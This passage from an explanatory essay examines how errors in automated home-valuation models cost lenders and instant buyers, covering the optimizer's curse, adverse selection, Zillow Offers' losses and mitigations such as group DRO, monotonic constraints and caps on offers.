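The paper does not measure estimation errors or losses on the loans. Gambacorta and colleagues conclude that AI banks respond less to the general economy and more to each firm's condition. This could make lending steadier, but it could also mean that the scores missed a danger all the borrowers shared. Data on which loans later defaulted would help decide between these interpretations.

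### Why an overestimate costs more

Suppose a bank lends 80% of a home's estimated value and takes the home as collateral, meaning that the bank can sell it if the borrower stops paying. Ignoring repayments and legal costs, the bank's loss on a default is

loss = the larger of zero and (0.8 × estimate − sale price)

The table applies this to a home that was worth $500,000 when the bank made the loan.

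| Estimate | Loan | Loss if the home sells for $500,000 | Loss if it sells for $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 (40% too low) | $240,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $500,000 (correct) | $400,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $517,000 (3.4% too high) | $413,600 | $0 | $13,600 |
| $700,000 (40% too high) | $560,000 | $60,000 | $160,000 |

The 40% underestimate gives the bank a very safe loan, but the extra collateral can't cover its loss on the overvalued home. If the borrower with the $240,000 loan defaults and the home sells for $500,000, the bank keeps only what it is owed and the rest goes to the borrower. The bank also earns less interest because it lent $160,000 less than it would have with a correct estimate. At a profit margin of 2%, that costs it $3,200 a year.

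If house prices stay steady, an overestimate costs this bank nothing until it exceeds 25%. Model B's errors of 3.4% would never cause a loss, but a 40% overestimate by model A would if the borrower defaulted. After a 20% fall in prices, any overestimate can cause a loss. A fall in prices affects many homes at once, and borrowers are more likely to default in the same conditions, so shared errors and one-sided costs together cause larger losses than either would alone.

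Thresholds can also make underestimates expensive. Suppose a company has borrowed $10 million against an office building, and the lender can demand early repayment if the loan exceeds 75% of the building's estimated value. The building is worth $14 million, so the loan is 71% of its true value. If a model estimates $13 million, the loan is 77% of the estimate, and the company may have to sell the building in a hurry. Overestimating another building later would not help this company.

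Lenders charge more when a home's value is uncertain. In *Collateral Value Uncertainty and Mortgage Credit Provision*, Jiang and Zhang found that when house prices were more widely dispersed, mortgage applications were more likely to be turned down, and loans had higher interest rates and were smaller relative to the price. A lender with thousands of mortgages would have little reason to do this if errors in the value of collateral cancelled out. Jiang and Zhang's explanation involves lenders' concern about recovering their money and the risk that an appraisal comes in too low, so part of the cost of uncertainty falls on buyers.

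Errors that all go the same way cannot cancel, and people can make these errors too. Kruger and Maturana (2017), in *Collateral Misreporting in the RMBS Market*, compared human appraisals with an automated valuation model's estimates for mortgages that banks had bundled into securities. The appraisals were 5% higher on average. Of the appraisals for home purchases, 45% exactly equalled the purchase price and almost none fell below it. Larger overestimates predicted more late payments and bigger losses on the securities, but had essentially no effect on what investors paid for them. Kruger and Maturana conclude that the bias was intentional. Replacing the model with human appraisers would therefore have made the errors more one-sided.

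Borrowing makes shared errors more dangerous. Suppose a bank has $1 billion of loans, financed with $950 million of borrowed money and $50 million of its own. With the standard deviations used above, its estimate of the total repayment is typically off by about $2 million if the errors on individual loans are independent, and by about $45 million if they have a correlation of 0.05. If the total follows a normal distribution, the chance of a shortfall larger than the bank's $50 million is about 13% with the correlated errors and practically zero with independent ones. A bank that fails in a bad year can't use the surplus from a later good year to offset the loss.

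### Estimates that change prices

Published estimates can also make errors correlated by influencing the prices that the model later learns from. In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2023) measured this for Zillow's estimates, called Zestimates, in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. High estimates and high prices naturally go together, so the researchers used three updates to Zillow's formula in 2019 that abruptly changed the estimates of most homes for reasons unrelated to the homes themselves.

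A 1% higher estimate before a home went on the market raised the asking price by 0.733% on average. Among homes with the same asking price, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by a further 0.081%. Zillow then used the new prices to update its estimates for that home and comparable ones, creating a feedback loop.

Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, found a smaller effect with a similar method. About 15% of a change in the estimate passed into the sale price. They also found that a $10,000 higher sale price raised the estimates of about 25 similar homes by $2,000 or more each. On these figures, a $100,000 overestimate would raise a home's sale price by $15,000, which would raise the estimates of about 25 other homes by at least $3,000 each. Each of these errors is small, but they do not average out because they all go in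 the same direction.

Feedback can also make the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a home would sell for $500,000 without any estimate, and the model publishes $600,000. If the sale price moves 15% of the way toward the estimate, the home sells for $515,000. The measured error is 16.5% instead of 20%, though the model has not improved. In Malik and Manzoor's theory, sellers then put more trust in the estimates, prices follow them more closely and the measured error falls again. In the extreme case, homes sell for whatever the model estimates, so the measured error is zero and the prices are unrelated to what buyers would otherwise have paid.

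Malik and Manzoor's real-world evidence for this overconfidence is indirect. When Zillow updated its formula in June 2021, its published ranges widened from 22.7% to 24.7%, even though its average error fell from 4.36% to 3.41%. The earlier ranges may have been too narrow, but Malik and Manzoor say this does not confirm their theory.

Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values*, simulated a city in which underestimates and overestimates both push prices up. If the program undervalues a home, competing buyers still pay the true price, and the program then values the location more highly. If it overvalues a home, the seller gets the inflated price and the neighbours expect more for theirs. But the simulation assumes that no home sells for less than its published estimate and that the seller's market never ends. Malik and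 Manzoor's 15% suggests that real prices follow the estimates much more loosely.

Fu and colleagues found that the disturbances fade because each step of the loop passes on only part of an error, and because Zillow's averaging over comparable homes lets high and low errors offset each other. They tested this on the pandemic by comparing postcodes that had unusually high prices just after a national emergency was declared in March 2020 with postcodes that had unusually low ones. The gaps closed within a few months.

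Any error should shrink at each step, but a brittle model's errors are less certain to offset each other across homes. If a formula overvalues every home with a boathouse, comparing one such home with others does not remove the error.

### Where the defence holds

Averaging works well for someone who needs only a total, provided the errors are close to independent and no single sum dominates. An economist adding up a country's housing wealth can tolerate large errors on individual homes. So can a county that needs a fixed amount of property tax, because overcharging one owner offsets undercharging another. The errors do not cancel for the owners, because each pays a separate bill.

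Published estimates can also help people on average despite their errors. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* reports that Zestimates increase buyers' gains and sellers' profits, mainly because sellers who are less uncertain about a home's value can wait for a buyer who really wants it.

A lender can tolerate a brittle model if the loans the model gets wrong make up little of the total value. Even if every error on a rare group is in the same direction, the effect on the total is at most the group's share of the value times its percentage error. For the expensive unusual homes in the example, that is 9.2% × 40%, or 3.7%, which would be serious for a bank with 5% of its own money at stake. If houseboats make up 0.1% of the value and the model overestimates all of them by 40%, the total is only 0.04% too high. The lender can work this out only if it knows which of its loans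 are on houseboats.

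## How decisions pick out the overestimates

When a company uses estimates to decide which homes to buy, overestimated homes make up a larger share of its purchases than of the homes it considered. This happens because a high estimate makes a home look like a bargain. Sellers' decisions have a similar effect, because owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high.

### The optimizer's curse

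*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimate of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

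If three identical houses have estimates with a standard deviation of $20,000, a buyer who picks the one with the highest estimate will overvalue it by $17,000 on average. This average error grows with the number of options, from 0.56 standard deviations with two options to 1.54 with ten and about 2 with 30.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the average disappointment can't be negative. Call the chosen option C and the option that is truly the best B. Then

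estimate of C − value of C ≥ estimate of C − value of B ≥ estimate of B − value of B

The first step holds because B is worth at least as much as C, and the second because C has the highest estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, the last quantity averages zero, so the first quantity, the disappointment, averages zero or more.

The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value, because the buyer then picks the best one more often. Some of the 2006 paper's figures for three options with evenly spaced true values were wrong. Tim Nieman, a consultant, noticed the errors, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced them to a fault in the paper's simulation.

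| Gap between true values, in standard deviations | Chance of choosing the best option | Disappointment, 2006 | Disappointment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The correction doesn't change the 0.85 figure, but the curse fades much more slowly than the paper first reported. Ben-Haim's notes, written 12 years after the correction, still give the uncorrected figures.

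Shared errors make this problem smaller, even though they stop a portfolio's errors from cancelling. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the option with the higher estimate is overestimated by half that amount on average. If the errors are always the same, the average overestimate is zero. A model that overvalues every home in a town by 10% does not distort the choice between those homes, though a buyer who trusts it will overpay for any of them.

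Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the choices themselves can be sound even though the forecast of their total value is too high. Suppose a lender considers 10,000 applicants and would actually break even on each of them. Its estimates of the profit per loan are unbiased, with a standard deviation of $1,000, and it approves everyone with a positive estimate. It will then forecast a total profit of about $4 million and make nothing. The random variation in the forecast is only about $60,000, so nearly all of the error is bias, which more applicants would not reduce.

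### What a brittle model adds

The highest estimate comes from the upper end of the distribution, where a brittle model's rare but large overestimates are. In the example of the 10,000 homes, model A misses by 3% on ordinary homes and 40% on the 100 unusual ones, while model B misses by 3.4% on every home. Suppose every home is for sale at exactly what it is worth, and half of each model's errors are overestimates. An investor buys the 50 homes whose estimates exceed their asking prices by the largest percentage.

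With model B, the investor expects a gain of 3.4% and makes nothing. With model A, the investor expects a gain of 40% and also makes nothing, because all 50 purchases are unusual homes that the model overvalued by 40%. Unusual homes make up 1% of the market. Adding some real bargains to the market would not help. An ordinary home on sale at 10% below its value would appear to offer a gain of at most about 14%, so the overvalued homes would still rank first.

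Searching more widely makes this kind of mistake more likely. Model A badly overvalues one home in 200, so an investor who looks at 20 random homes has about a 10% chance of coming across such an error. The chance is 39% with 100 homes and 92% with 500.

The direction of the errors matters too. A tree model that cannot return a price above $1.8 million will underestimate any mansion worth more than that, so an investor who relies on it will miss good deals on these homes but not overpay for them.

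### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, which is what the buyer would have believed about the value without the estimate. If both the prior and the estimate's errors follow normal distributions,

corrected estimate = prior + w × (estimate − prior)

w = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of true values around the prior, and e is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The weight w is near 1 when the estimate is precise and near 0 when it is mostly noise. In the example with three worthless options, someone who knew they were all worth the same would set s = 0, and all three corrected estimates would be zero. Smith and Winkler show that choosing by corrected estimates removes the expected disappointment, provided the prior and the error sizes are right.

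Suppose homes in a district average $500,000, with a standard deviation of $100,000, and a model values an unusual home at $700,000. If the model's errors on such homes have a standard deviation of $200,000, the weight on the model's estimate is 0.2 and the corrected estimate is $540,000. If the model values an ordinary home at $560,000 and its errors on such homes have a standard deviation of $17,000, the corrected estimate is about $558,000, so the ordinary home now ranks first. If all the estimates had been equally noisy and shared one prior, the correction would have lowered both without changing their order.

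However, the correction requires knowing how large the model's error is on that kind of home. A developer who knew only model A's average error might use $17,000 for every home. The unusual home would then get a weight of 0.97 and a corrected estimate of about $694,000, so it would stay at the top of the list. Shrinkage fixes the ordinary optimizer's curse, but it does little about a brittle model's errors unless someone has already found them.

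Ben-Haim objects that the buyer needs a source for the prior. Past sales in the district are enough for ordinary homes, but there may be too few sales of houseboats, and a prior based on flats would lower the estimate for an expensive houseboat for no good reason.

### When the other side does the choosing

Even a company that doesn't choose deals by estimated profit can end up with the overestimates, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Adverse selection is the tendency of better-informed counterparties to accept offers mispriced in their favour. For example, an instant buyer, or iBuyer, uses an automated valuation model to offer cash for a home within hours, then resells it. The owner knows about the damp cellar and noisy neighbours, but these rarely appear in the data, so the owner may recognise that an offer is too high when the model does not account for them.

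Suppose a company values 100 similar-looking homes at $500,000 each and is right on average. Half are worth $525,000 and half $475,000, for reasons only the owners know. The company offers $485,000, which would earn it $15,000 per home if everyone accepted. All 50 owners of the worse homes accept, but only five of the others are willing to give up $40,000 for a quick sale. The 55 homes are worth about $479,500 on average, so the company loses about $5,500 on each. If it cuts its offer to $470,000, it can make money on the worse homes, but it will lose the last few owners of the better ones.

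The estimates in this example are no more than 5.3% from the truth. A brittle model can cause much larger losses on a few homes. Suppose a company uses model A to offer all 10,000 owners its estimate less 5%, and every home is worth $500,000. One ordinary owner in 50 wants a quick sale, so the company buys 198 ordinary homes and makes about $25,000 on each, or $4.95 million. But the model overvalues 50 unusual homes, and the company offers $665,000 for each. If all their owners accept, it loses $165,000 per home, or $8.25 million. Those homes are 0.5% of the market but a fifth of the company's purchases, and 30 such sales are enough to cancel the profit on ordinary homes. The model also undervalues 50 unusual homes by 40%, but their owners refuse the offers, so those errors don't reduce the loss.

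Competition between lenders can produce the same result without any hidden information. If five lenders estimate a borrower's risk and the borrower takes the cheapest loan, it will usually come from the lender with the lowest estimate. If the true chance of default is 3% and the lenders' estimates are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the lowest of the five estimates will be about 2.4% on average. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Gelman notes that it is mathematically similar to the optimizer's curse.

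### Evidence from instant buyers

*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) studied instant buyers in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, a suburb of Atlanta, from 2013 to 2018. Its data cover about 6,000 purchases by these companies and almost 900,000 other sales. The companies paid 3.6% less than other buyers of similar homes in the same postcode and quarter, or about $9,000 less on an average home. They resold the homes, mostly within six months, for 1.6% more than other sellers received. Their gross margin was about 5%, before operating costs and the fees that sellers paid them.

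To find out which homes are hard to value, the researchers fitted a price formula to sales from 2006 to 2012, before instant buyers existed, and recorded which features went with large errors. The companies bought almost none of the quarter of homes that were hardest to price. A home with a predicted error 10 percentage points larger was 0.79 percentage points less likely to go to an instant buyer, compared with an average chance of about 0.6%. The drop is larger than the average because the estimate comes from fitting a straight line, but it still indicates a strong effect. When the companies did buy hard-to-price homes, they earned their lowest returns on them, as adverse selection would predict.

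Recorded home features explained more than 80% of the price variation in instant buyers' deals and 68% in other deals. Buchak and colleagues take this as a sign that other buyers use information that the companies' formulas lack. Part of the gap could also be due to the companies buying more uniform homes, which any formula would price better.

The researchers then built a mathematical model of a housing market. Owners who need to move can list their home, which takes about 90 days, or sell to an instant buyer in 15. About 11% of homes need repairs that the owner knows about but the instant buyer detects only imperfectly. The researchers set the model's remaining numbers to match the 2018 data, then changed one feature at a time. The table gives results from the paper's 2022 revision.

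| Change to the model | Instant buyers' share of sales |
|---|---|
| None | about 5% |
| They cannot tell good homes from bad | just above 1% |
| They take 10 days longer to buy | below 1% |
| They take 90 days to buy | about 0% |
| Ordinary listings sell in about 30 days | close to 0% |
| They can rent homes out until they resell them | about 14% |

Speed matters at least as much as accuracy in this model. A company that spent longer inspecting each home would make fewer errors but lose the impatient sellers who make up nearly all of its customers.

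In an article for Columbia Business School, Piskorski, one of the four researchers, summarises a later finding from this work that a valuation error just above 5% of a home's value is enough to attract the owners of problem homes and collapse an instant buyer's market share. The gross margin is about the same size, which probably explains much of the result. The threshold comes from a simulation, since nobody has observed the same company at different levels of accuracy. It also applies to the typical error. Model A's average error of 3.37% is below the threshold, yet the company that used it in the example above lost money.

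Zhang, Lu and Gui, in *iBuyer vs Agent*, propose that instant buyers make part of the payment depend on the resale price, so that an owner who hides a fault would bear some of the loss. Their evidence is a theoretical model and a case study of US markets. The approach would make sellers less certain of how much cash they will receive, and that certainty is part of what instant buyers offer.

### Unusual, costly and remote homes

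Automated valuation models keep improving on ordinary measures. *A comparative study on artificial intelligence based automated valuation models* (IAAO Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, 2026) compared methods on homes in Adams County in the United States, Belfast and Eindhoven. The IAAO is the International Association of Assessing Officers, whose members value property for tax. Models that combine many decision trees consistently beat traditional regression in all three places, even with few features. But these measures do not show how well the models value the most unusual homes.

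In their 2025 master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Embedding-Enhanced Real Estate Valuation in Non-Metropolitan Sweden*, Smedenman and Sallén looked at individual failures. They combined a neural network with boosted trees, trained the model on house sales from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on sales from 2022. The average error was 15.9%, compared with 22.8% for a traditional linear formula, and 73.6% of the estimates were within 20% of the sale price.

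When Smedenman and Sallén divided the test homes into tenths by price, the most expensive tenth had an average error of 14.7%, lower than in the middle of the market. Yet the worst errors in kronor were nearly all on very expensive homes. The model valued a house that sold for 16.3 million kronor at 5.1 million, 69% too low, and one that sold for 19.3 million at 11.1 million. The average price in the most expensive tenth was only 5.6 million, so the few homes above about 12 million barely affected its score. A check by tenths of price, like the one for Cook County, would have missed these errors. Smedenman and Sallén attribute them to the shortage of such homes in the training data, and report that large errors also persist on extremely remote homes.

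Of the 50 worst estimates, only two were for homes outside the top price range, and both were overestimates. One house sold for 1.5 million kronor, and the model valued it at 5.2 million. Houses with similar features had sold for 4.7 to 6.8 million, and Booli, a commercial Swedish valuation service, valued it at 3.5 million. Perhaps the house had a fault missing from the records. The other sold for 4.3 million, less than half the model's estimate, though it had apparently sold for 12.5 million four years earlier.

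All 50 errors would affect a lender or a tax office. An instant buyer would be affected mainly by those two, since the owner of a 16-million-kronor house would turn down an offer of 5 million, while the owner of the 1.5-million-kronor house would gladly take 5.2 million. Neither error can confidently be called brittleness. An appraiser who visited the cheap house might have seen something wrong with it, but the low price may also have been due to chance.

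Buchak and colleagues found that homes on large plots were harder to price by formula, probably because plots differ in what an owner could build on them. The Welsh Government's *Testing land valuation methods* (2026) reports particular trouble with land sales above half a hectare, which need special treatment to account for economies of scale and planning limits.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow Offers was the instant-buying business of Zillow Group, which publishes the Zestimate. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had bought homes that quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly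 on homes it had not yet bought. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home Zillow bought that quarter, or about 8% of the average price of the homes it sold in the quarter, which was about $387,000. The average overpayment may have been smaller, because under accounting rules a company must write down homes that have lost value but cannot write up those that have gained.

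Buchak and colleagues argue that market conditions in 2021 made adverse selection likely. In June 2021, homes typically found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67% of US metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year before. Owners who could sell quickly on the open market had little reason to accept a discount from an instant buyer unless its offer was too high. In the researchers' simulation of such a market, about 80% of the homes that an instant buyer judged to be good were bad. They conclude that instant buyers should have bought less. Zillow's rivals appear to have done so in late 2021, but Zillow kept expanding.

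Hidden repairs alone could not account for the write-down. The 2022 revision puts the typical hidden repair at $1,490, so even if every home Zillow bought that quarter had needed one, the total would have been about $14 million, or 5% of the write-down. But owners who know roughly what their home would fetch can profit from an offer that is too high, even if the home has no hidden fault. Half of Zillow's published estimates for homes not on the market were still off by more than 7% in 2025, so a company that bought mostly homes it had overvalued could well overpay by 8%. (Zillow Offers may have had better information about the homes it bought.) Comparing the homes whose owners accepted with those whose owners refused would settle this, but Zillow did not publish that comparison.

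Barton blamed the difficulty of forecasting home prices. An instant buyer has to estimate what a home will sell for after it has been renovated and listed, which may be months away. If Zillow expected prices to rise by 2% a month for four months and they stayed flat, it would overvalue every home by about 8%, even if no owner knew anything that Zillow did not. Zillow also expected losses on homes it had yet to buy, which fits this explanation because it had presumably agreed to many of those prices before it lowered its forecasts. However, Barton had some reason to prefer this explanation, because unpredictable prices make a company look less bad than careless offers do.

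Zillow's rapid expansion explains the size of its loss better than it explains the cause. Zillow bought more than three homes for each one it sold, so its inventory grew in three months by about 6,600 homes, worth roughly $2.6 billion at the average sale price. An 8% error on a tenth as many homes would have cost about $30 million. Expansion may also have made the errors worse, because a company that wants to buy more homes has to make more generous offers, and more of those will be overpayments.

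Lack of renovation capacity was a smaller factor. Zillow blamed limits on renovation and resale for its homes division's sales falling short that quarter, at $1.2 billion against a forecast of about $1.45 billion. Delays postpone revenue, add holding costs and lengthen the period over which a company has to forecast prices, but they do not explain why Zillow paid too much for homes.

Most likely, Zillow's forecasts were too high for many homes at once, owners' choices added to the overpayment, and rapid buying turned a bad margin into a loss large enough to close the business. The evidence for the forecasting failure is stronger than the evidence for the effect of owners' choices, because the company itself reported the failure.

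Brittleness, in the sense of large errors on unusual homes, probably did not cause Zillow's losses. If the model had priced ordinary homes correctly and Zillow had overpaid by $155,000, or 40% of a typical price, on unusual ones, about 2,000 of the 9,680 purchases would have had to be unusual to produce the total loss. Instant buyers mostly avoid such homes. Zillow did not publish losses for each home, and the total doesn't show how they were spread, but it is too large for a few disastrous purchases to be a likely cause.

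Zillow's failure counts as brittleness only if the pandemic housing boom is treated as the rare case, which would make every home Zillow bought a rare case too. Otherwise it could be called drift, like the failure of Google's flu model. Either way, testing on unusual homes would not have given a warning, but testing on earlier periods when prices changed direction might have.

### The other instant buyers

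Piskorski puts Zillow's total losses on instant buying at nearly $900 million. Redfin, another property website, closed its programme in 2022. Opendoor, the largest instant buyer in the study by Buchak and colleagues, stayed in business but kept losing money. Piskorski reports that its net loss was generally between 5% and 15% of revenue. He adds that such companies are still growing and that Amazon also took years to become profitable.

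His article covers events only up to mid-2025, so it does not show whether Opendoor's results improved in 2026. Opendoor's losses do not prove that its valuations were poor, since a company can price homes well and still spend more on staff, interest and repairs than a 5% gross margin covers. In simulations by Buchak and colleagues, instant buyers would account for no more than about 20% of sales even with perfect technology, partly because the homes they buy stand empty until resold.

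## What limits the damage

A developer can make a model less brittle by changing how it learns. A company can also limit how much money depends on any one estimate, without changing the model. Bank regulators have published guidance that touches on both.

### Counting rare cases more than once

Reweighting multiplies the errors on rare cases in the training loss. In the earlier example, 100 of the 100,000 past sales were houseboats, and the model's error was 3% on ordinary homes and 40% on houseboats. If each houseboat counts 100 times, houseboats carry about 9% of the total weight, and the loss is 0.909 × 3% + 0.091 × 40%, or about 6.4%. Cutting the houseboat error to 3% would more than halve this loss. Without the weights, the same improvement would lower the loss by about 1%.

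The Waterbirds and Cook County results above suggest that this works when the data include the rare cases. In Cook County, it reduced overall accuracy only slightly.

A weight of 100 also multiplies the influence of an unusual sale, so one houseboat whose price was inflated by a bidding war could distort the estimates for all the others. Weights stop working if the model memorises its training data. A large network can reproduce all 100 houseboat prices exactly, and multiplying an error of zero by 100 has no effect. Developers therefore combine reweighting with measures against memorisation, such as stopping training early.

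### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group the model serves worst. The developer divides the training data into groups, and the training program looks for the parameters θ that achieve

minimum over θ of [maximum over groups g of L_g(θ)]

where L_g(θ) is the model's average loss on group g. On the 10,000 homes, model A scores 40% on this objective and model B scores 3.4%, so group DRO prefers model B by a wide margin. The cost is 0.03 percentage points of average error.

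The usual algorithm gives each group a weight. After every batch, it multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × the group's loss), where η is a small number the developer chooses, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. Suppose ordinary homes and houseboats start with equal weights, their losses are 0.03 and 0.40, and η is 1. The houseboats' weight rises to 0.59 after one step and would reach 0.98 after ten if the losses stayed the same. As the model learns to price houseboats, the weights change more slowly, and they settle when the two losses are equal.

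Group DRO can go wrong when one group is inherently unpredictable. Suppose nobody could price castles with an error below 25%. Once the houseboat error is below that, castles have the largest error, and the error on ordinary homes could rise from 3% to 24% without making the objective worse. One repair is to subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss that anyone could achieve on it, so that training focuses on the group with the most avoidable error. The developer then has to estimate that lowest loss, which is hard for a group with few sales.

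Both methods need someone to identify the rare cases, and neither can help with a kind of home that has no sales in the data. Schwarzer and Niekum's training for predictable failure also needs the rare cases identified. The loss of accuracy on ordinary cases is not always small. In the SpuriVerse study, two models became less accurate on ordinary pictures after being fine-tuned on cases where shortcuts fail.

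### Constraints

A developer who knows something about prices can build it into the model. The most common constraint of this kind is monotonicity. For floor area, it means that the larger of two otherwise identical homes must not get a lower price.

LightGBM, the boosted-tree program that Cook County uses, has a setting that keeps a home's estimated value from falling when only its floor area increases. The program then rejects any split on floor area that would give the larger homes a lower value, and it stops splits further down the tree from reversing that order. A developer can get the same guarantee in a ReLU network by keeping every weight between floor area and the output at zero or above.

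If the training data contain only four homes between 300 and 320 square metres, all in need of repair, an unconstrained tree may learn that a 300-square-metre home is worth $80,000 less than a 299-square-metre one. The constrained tree prices the larger homes at least as high as the smaller ones. A true constraint rules out only wrong formulas, so it should reduce average accuracy only slightly, and it may improve accuracy where data are sparse.

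But the constraint does not correct the estimates for the $9 million mansion. A tree that returns $1.8 million for every home above 400 square metres already satisfies it, because the tree never lowers the price as floor area grows. So does the network that valued the mansion at $18 million. A false constraint makes estimates worse. An extra bedroom adds value to most homes, but a sixth bedroom in a 70-square-metre flat may well reduce it if the floor area stays the same.

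### Computing what is known

In a hybrid model, a program calculates the part of the answer that follows a known rule, and the model learns only the remainder:

estimate = rule(features) + learned remainder

A rule fully determines an invoice total or the interest on a loan, leaving nothing for a model to learn. Applying the rule directly is much safer than having a model imitate it. Even symbolic regression missed about a quarter of the out-of-range answers in the TabularMath experiments.

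For a house, the rule can be a straight line. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* describes a method of this kind, which first fits a simple formula and then trains a forest on the remainder, the actual price minus the formula's estimate. The straight line from the earlier example values the $9 million mansion at $6.4 million. The forest adds the average remainder of the largest training homes, say −$50,000. The resulting estimate of $6.35 million is 29% too low, compared with 80% for the tree alone. The forest can still correct the line wherever there are sales, so estimates for ordinary homes need not get worse.

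The rule must also hold for cases the data don't cover. For example, a formula that adds the value of the land to the value of the building makes no sense for a houseboat. Language models can also apply the right rule to the wrong inputs. In the spreadsheet tests described earlier, misread instructions were the largest cause of failure even though software did the arithmetic.

### Limits on use

A company can declare a range of valid inputs and refuse to price anything outside it. Zillow similarly withholds estimates for about 6% of the homes in its data. Narrower limits lead to more refusals. By the earlier calculation, excluding the most extreme 1% of homes on each of 20 independent features would make the company refuse about 18% of all homes, while excluding the most extreme 0.1% would make it refuse about 2%. Separate limits on each feature also miss odd combinations such as the six-bedroom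 flat, which a distance measure can catch.

The instant buyer from the previous section offered its estimate less 5% for homes that were each worth $500,000. Its profit of $4.95 million on 198 ordinary homes did not cover its loss on the 50 homes that model A had overvalued by 40%.

| Limit | Loss on overvalued homes | Overall result | Must the company recognise unusual homes? |
|---|---|---|---|
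| None | $8.25 million | −$3.3 million | No |
| No offer above $550,000 | $2.5 million | +$2.45 million | No |
| Unusual homes get 20% below the estimate | $3 million | +$1.95 million | Yes |
| No offers on unusual homes | $0 | +$4.95 million | Yes |
| A $600 appraisal whenever an owner accepts | $0, plus $0.15 million in fees | +$4.8 million | No |

The cap on offers works even when nobody knows which estimates are wrong, which matters because a brittle model's worst errors are the ones nobody has found. It works so well here only because every home has the same value. A company that buys homes worth between $200,000 and $2 million would have to base each cap on something other than the model, such as the prices of similar homes nearby. Even that would have failed for the Swedish house that sold for 1.5 million kronor, because similar houses had sold for far more. If Zillow's forecasts were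 about 8% too high on many homes at once, a cap on each offer would not have prevented its loss, but a cap on the number of unsold homes would have limited it.

Wider margins protect a company only if they are as wide as the error. If the model overvalues a home by 40%, the owner still profits from selling unless the offer is at least 28.6% below the estimate, and almost no other owners will sell at that discount. A lender can make better use of a margin, because borrowers do not choose loans solely by how much the model overvalues their homes. Zillow's example estimate of $260,503 has a range that starts at $226,638. A bank that lends 80% of the lower figure lends $181,310 instead of $208,402. The smaller loan is safe against a larger error, provided that the range is accurate for that kind of home.

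A simpler model can take over when an input falls outside the main model's range. In Cook County, the linear formula was less accurate than LightGBM on average, so a company would not want to use it for every home, but for the mansion the straight line does far better than the tree. The simpler model can also run alongside the main one, so that a large gap between their estimates triggers a review. This check misses errors that both models make, as they will if no column records that the home floats.

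Referral to a person is worthwhile when

chance of a bad estimate × loss if nobody catches it > cost of the review

The first term depends on when the appraiser reviews the estimates. Owners of overvalued homes are the most eager to sell, so an appraiser who checks after owners accept has to find the 50 bad estimates among 248 homes instead of 10,000. The table assumes that the appraiser spots every error and that the company can withdraw its offer. Checking also delays the purchase, and in the simulation by Buchak and colleagues, instant buyers that took ten days longer to buy lost most of their market share.

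### Whether people do better

Human appraisers also make large errors, and they make more of them where sales are scarce. Among homes whose mortgages Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac acquired between 2012 and 2016, more than a quarter of rural properties had appraisals over 5% above the contract price, compared with 12.7% in urban areas. (Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders.) Rural areas have fewer comparable sales and more varied homes. An appraiser usually chooses three to five recent sales, adjusts them for differences and decides how much each should count, and every step leaves room to push the figure up.

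Appraisers also have a reason to push their estimates up. A low appraisal may force the buyer to find a larger deposit, and about 32% of sales with an appraisal below the contract price fall through. More than 90% of appraisals match or exceed the price. On a purchase, the lender bases the loan on the lower of the two figures, so a generous appraisal doesn't enlarge the loan, but the lender loses the warning that the buyer is paying too much.

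Models trained on 336,216 rural appraisals and tested on 84,154 others made errors in both directions, but the errors were large. The best model, a random forest, had a root-mean-square error of 0.297 in the logarithm of the price, equivalent to an estimate 26% too low or 35% too high. This looks far worse than the appraisers' record, but the appraisers could usually see the contract price and the models could not. The test also left out the cheapest and most expensive 1% of sales, so it doesn't show how the models perform on the homes where a brittle model is most likely to fail.

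These figures are a good reason not to send every estimate to an appraiser, who may only confirm the contract price. They are a weaker reason not to refer unusual homes, because an appraiser who visits can find out that a home floats or has a damp cellar, and retraining a model can't recover those facts from data that doesn't include them. The visit would be more useful if the company didn't tell the appraiser the agreed price or the model's estimate.

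### American guidance for banks

On 17 April 2026, three American bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that had been in place since 2011. They were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

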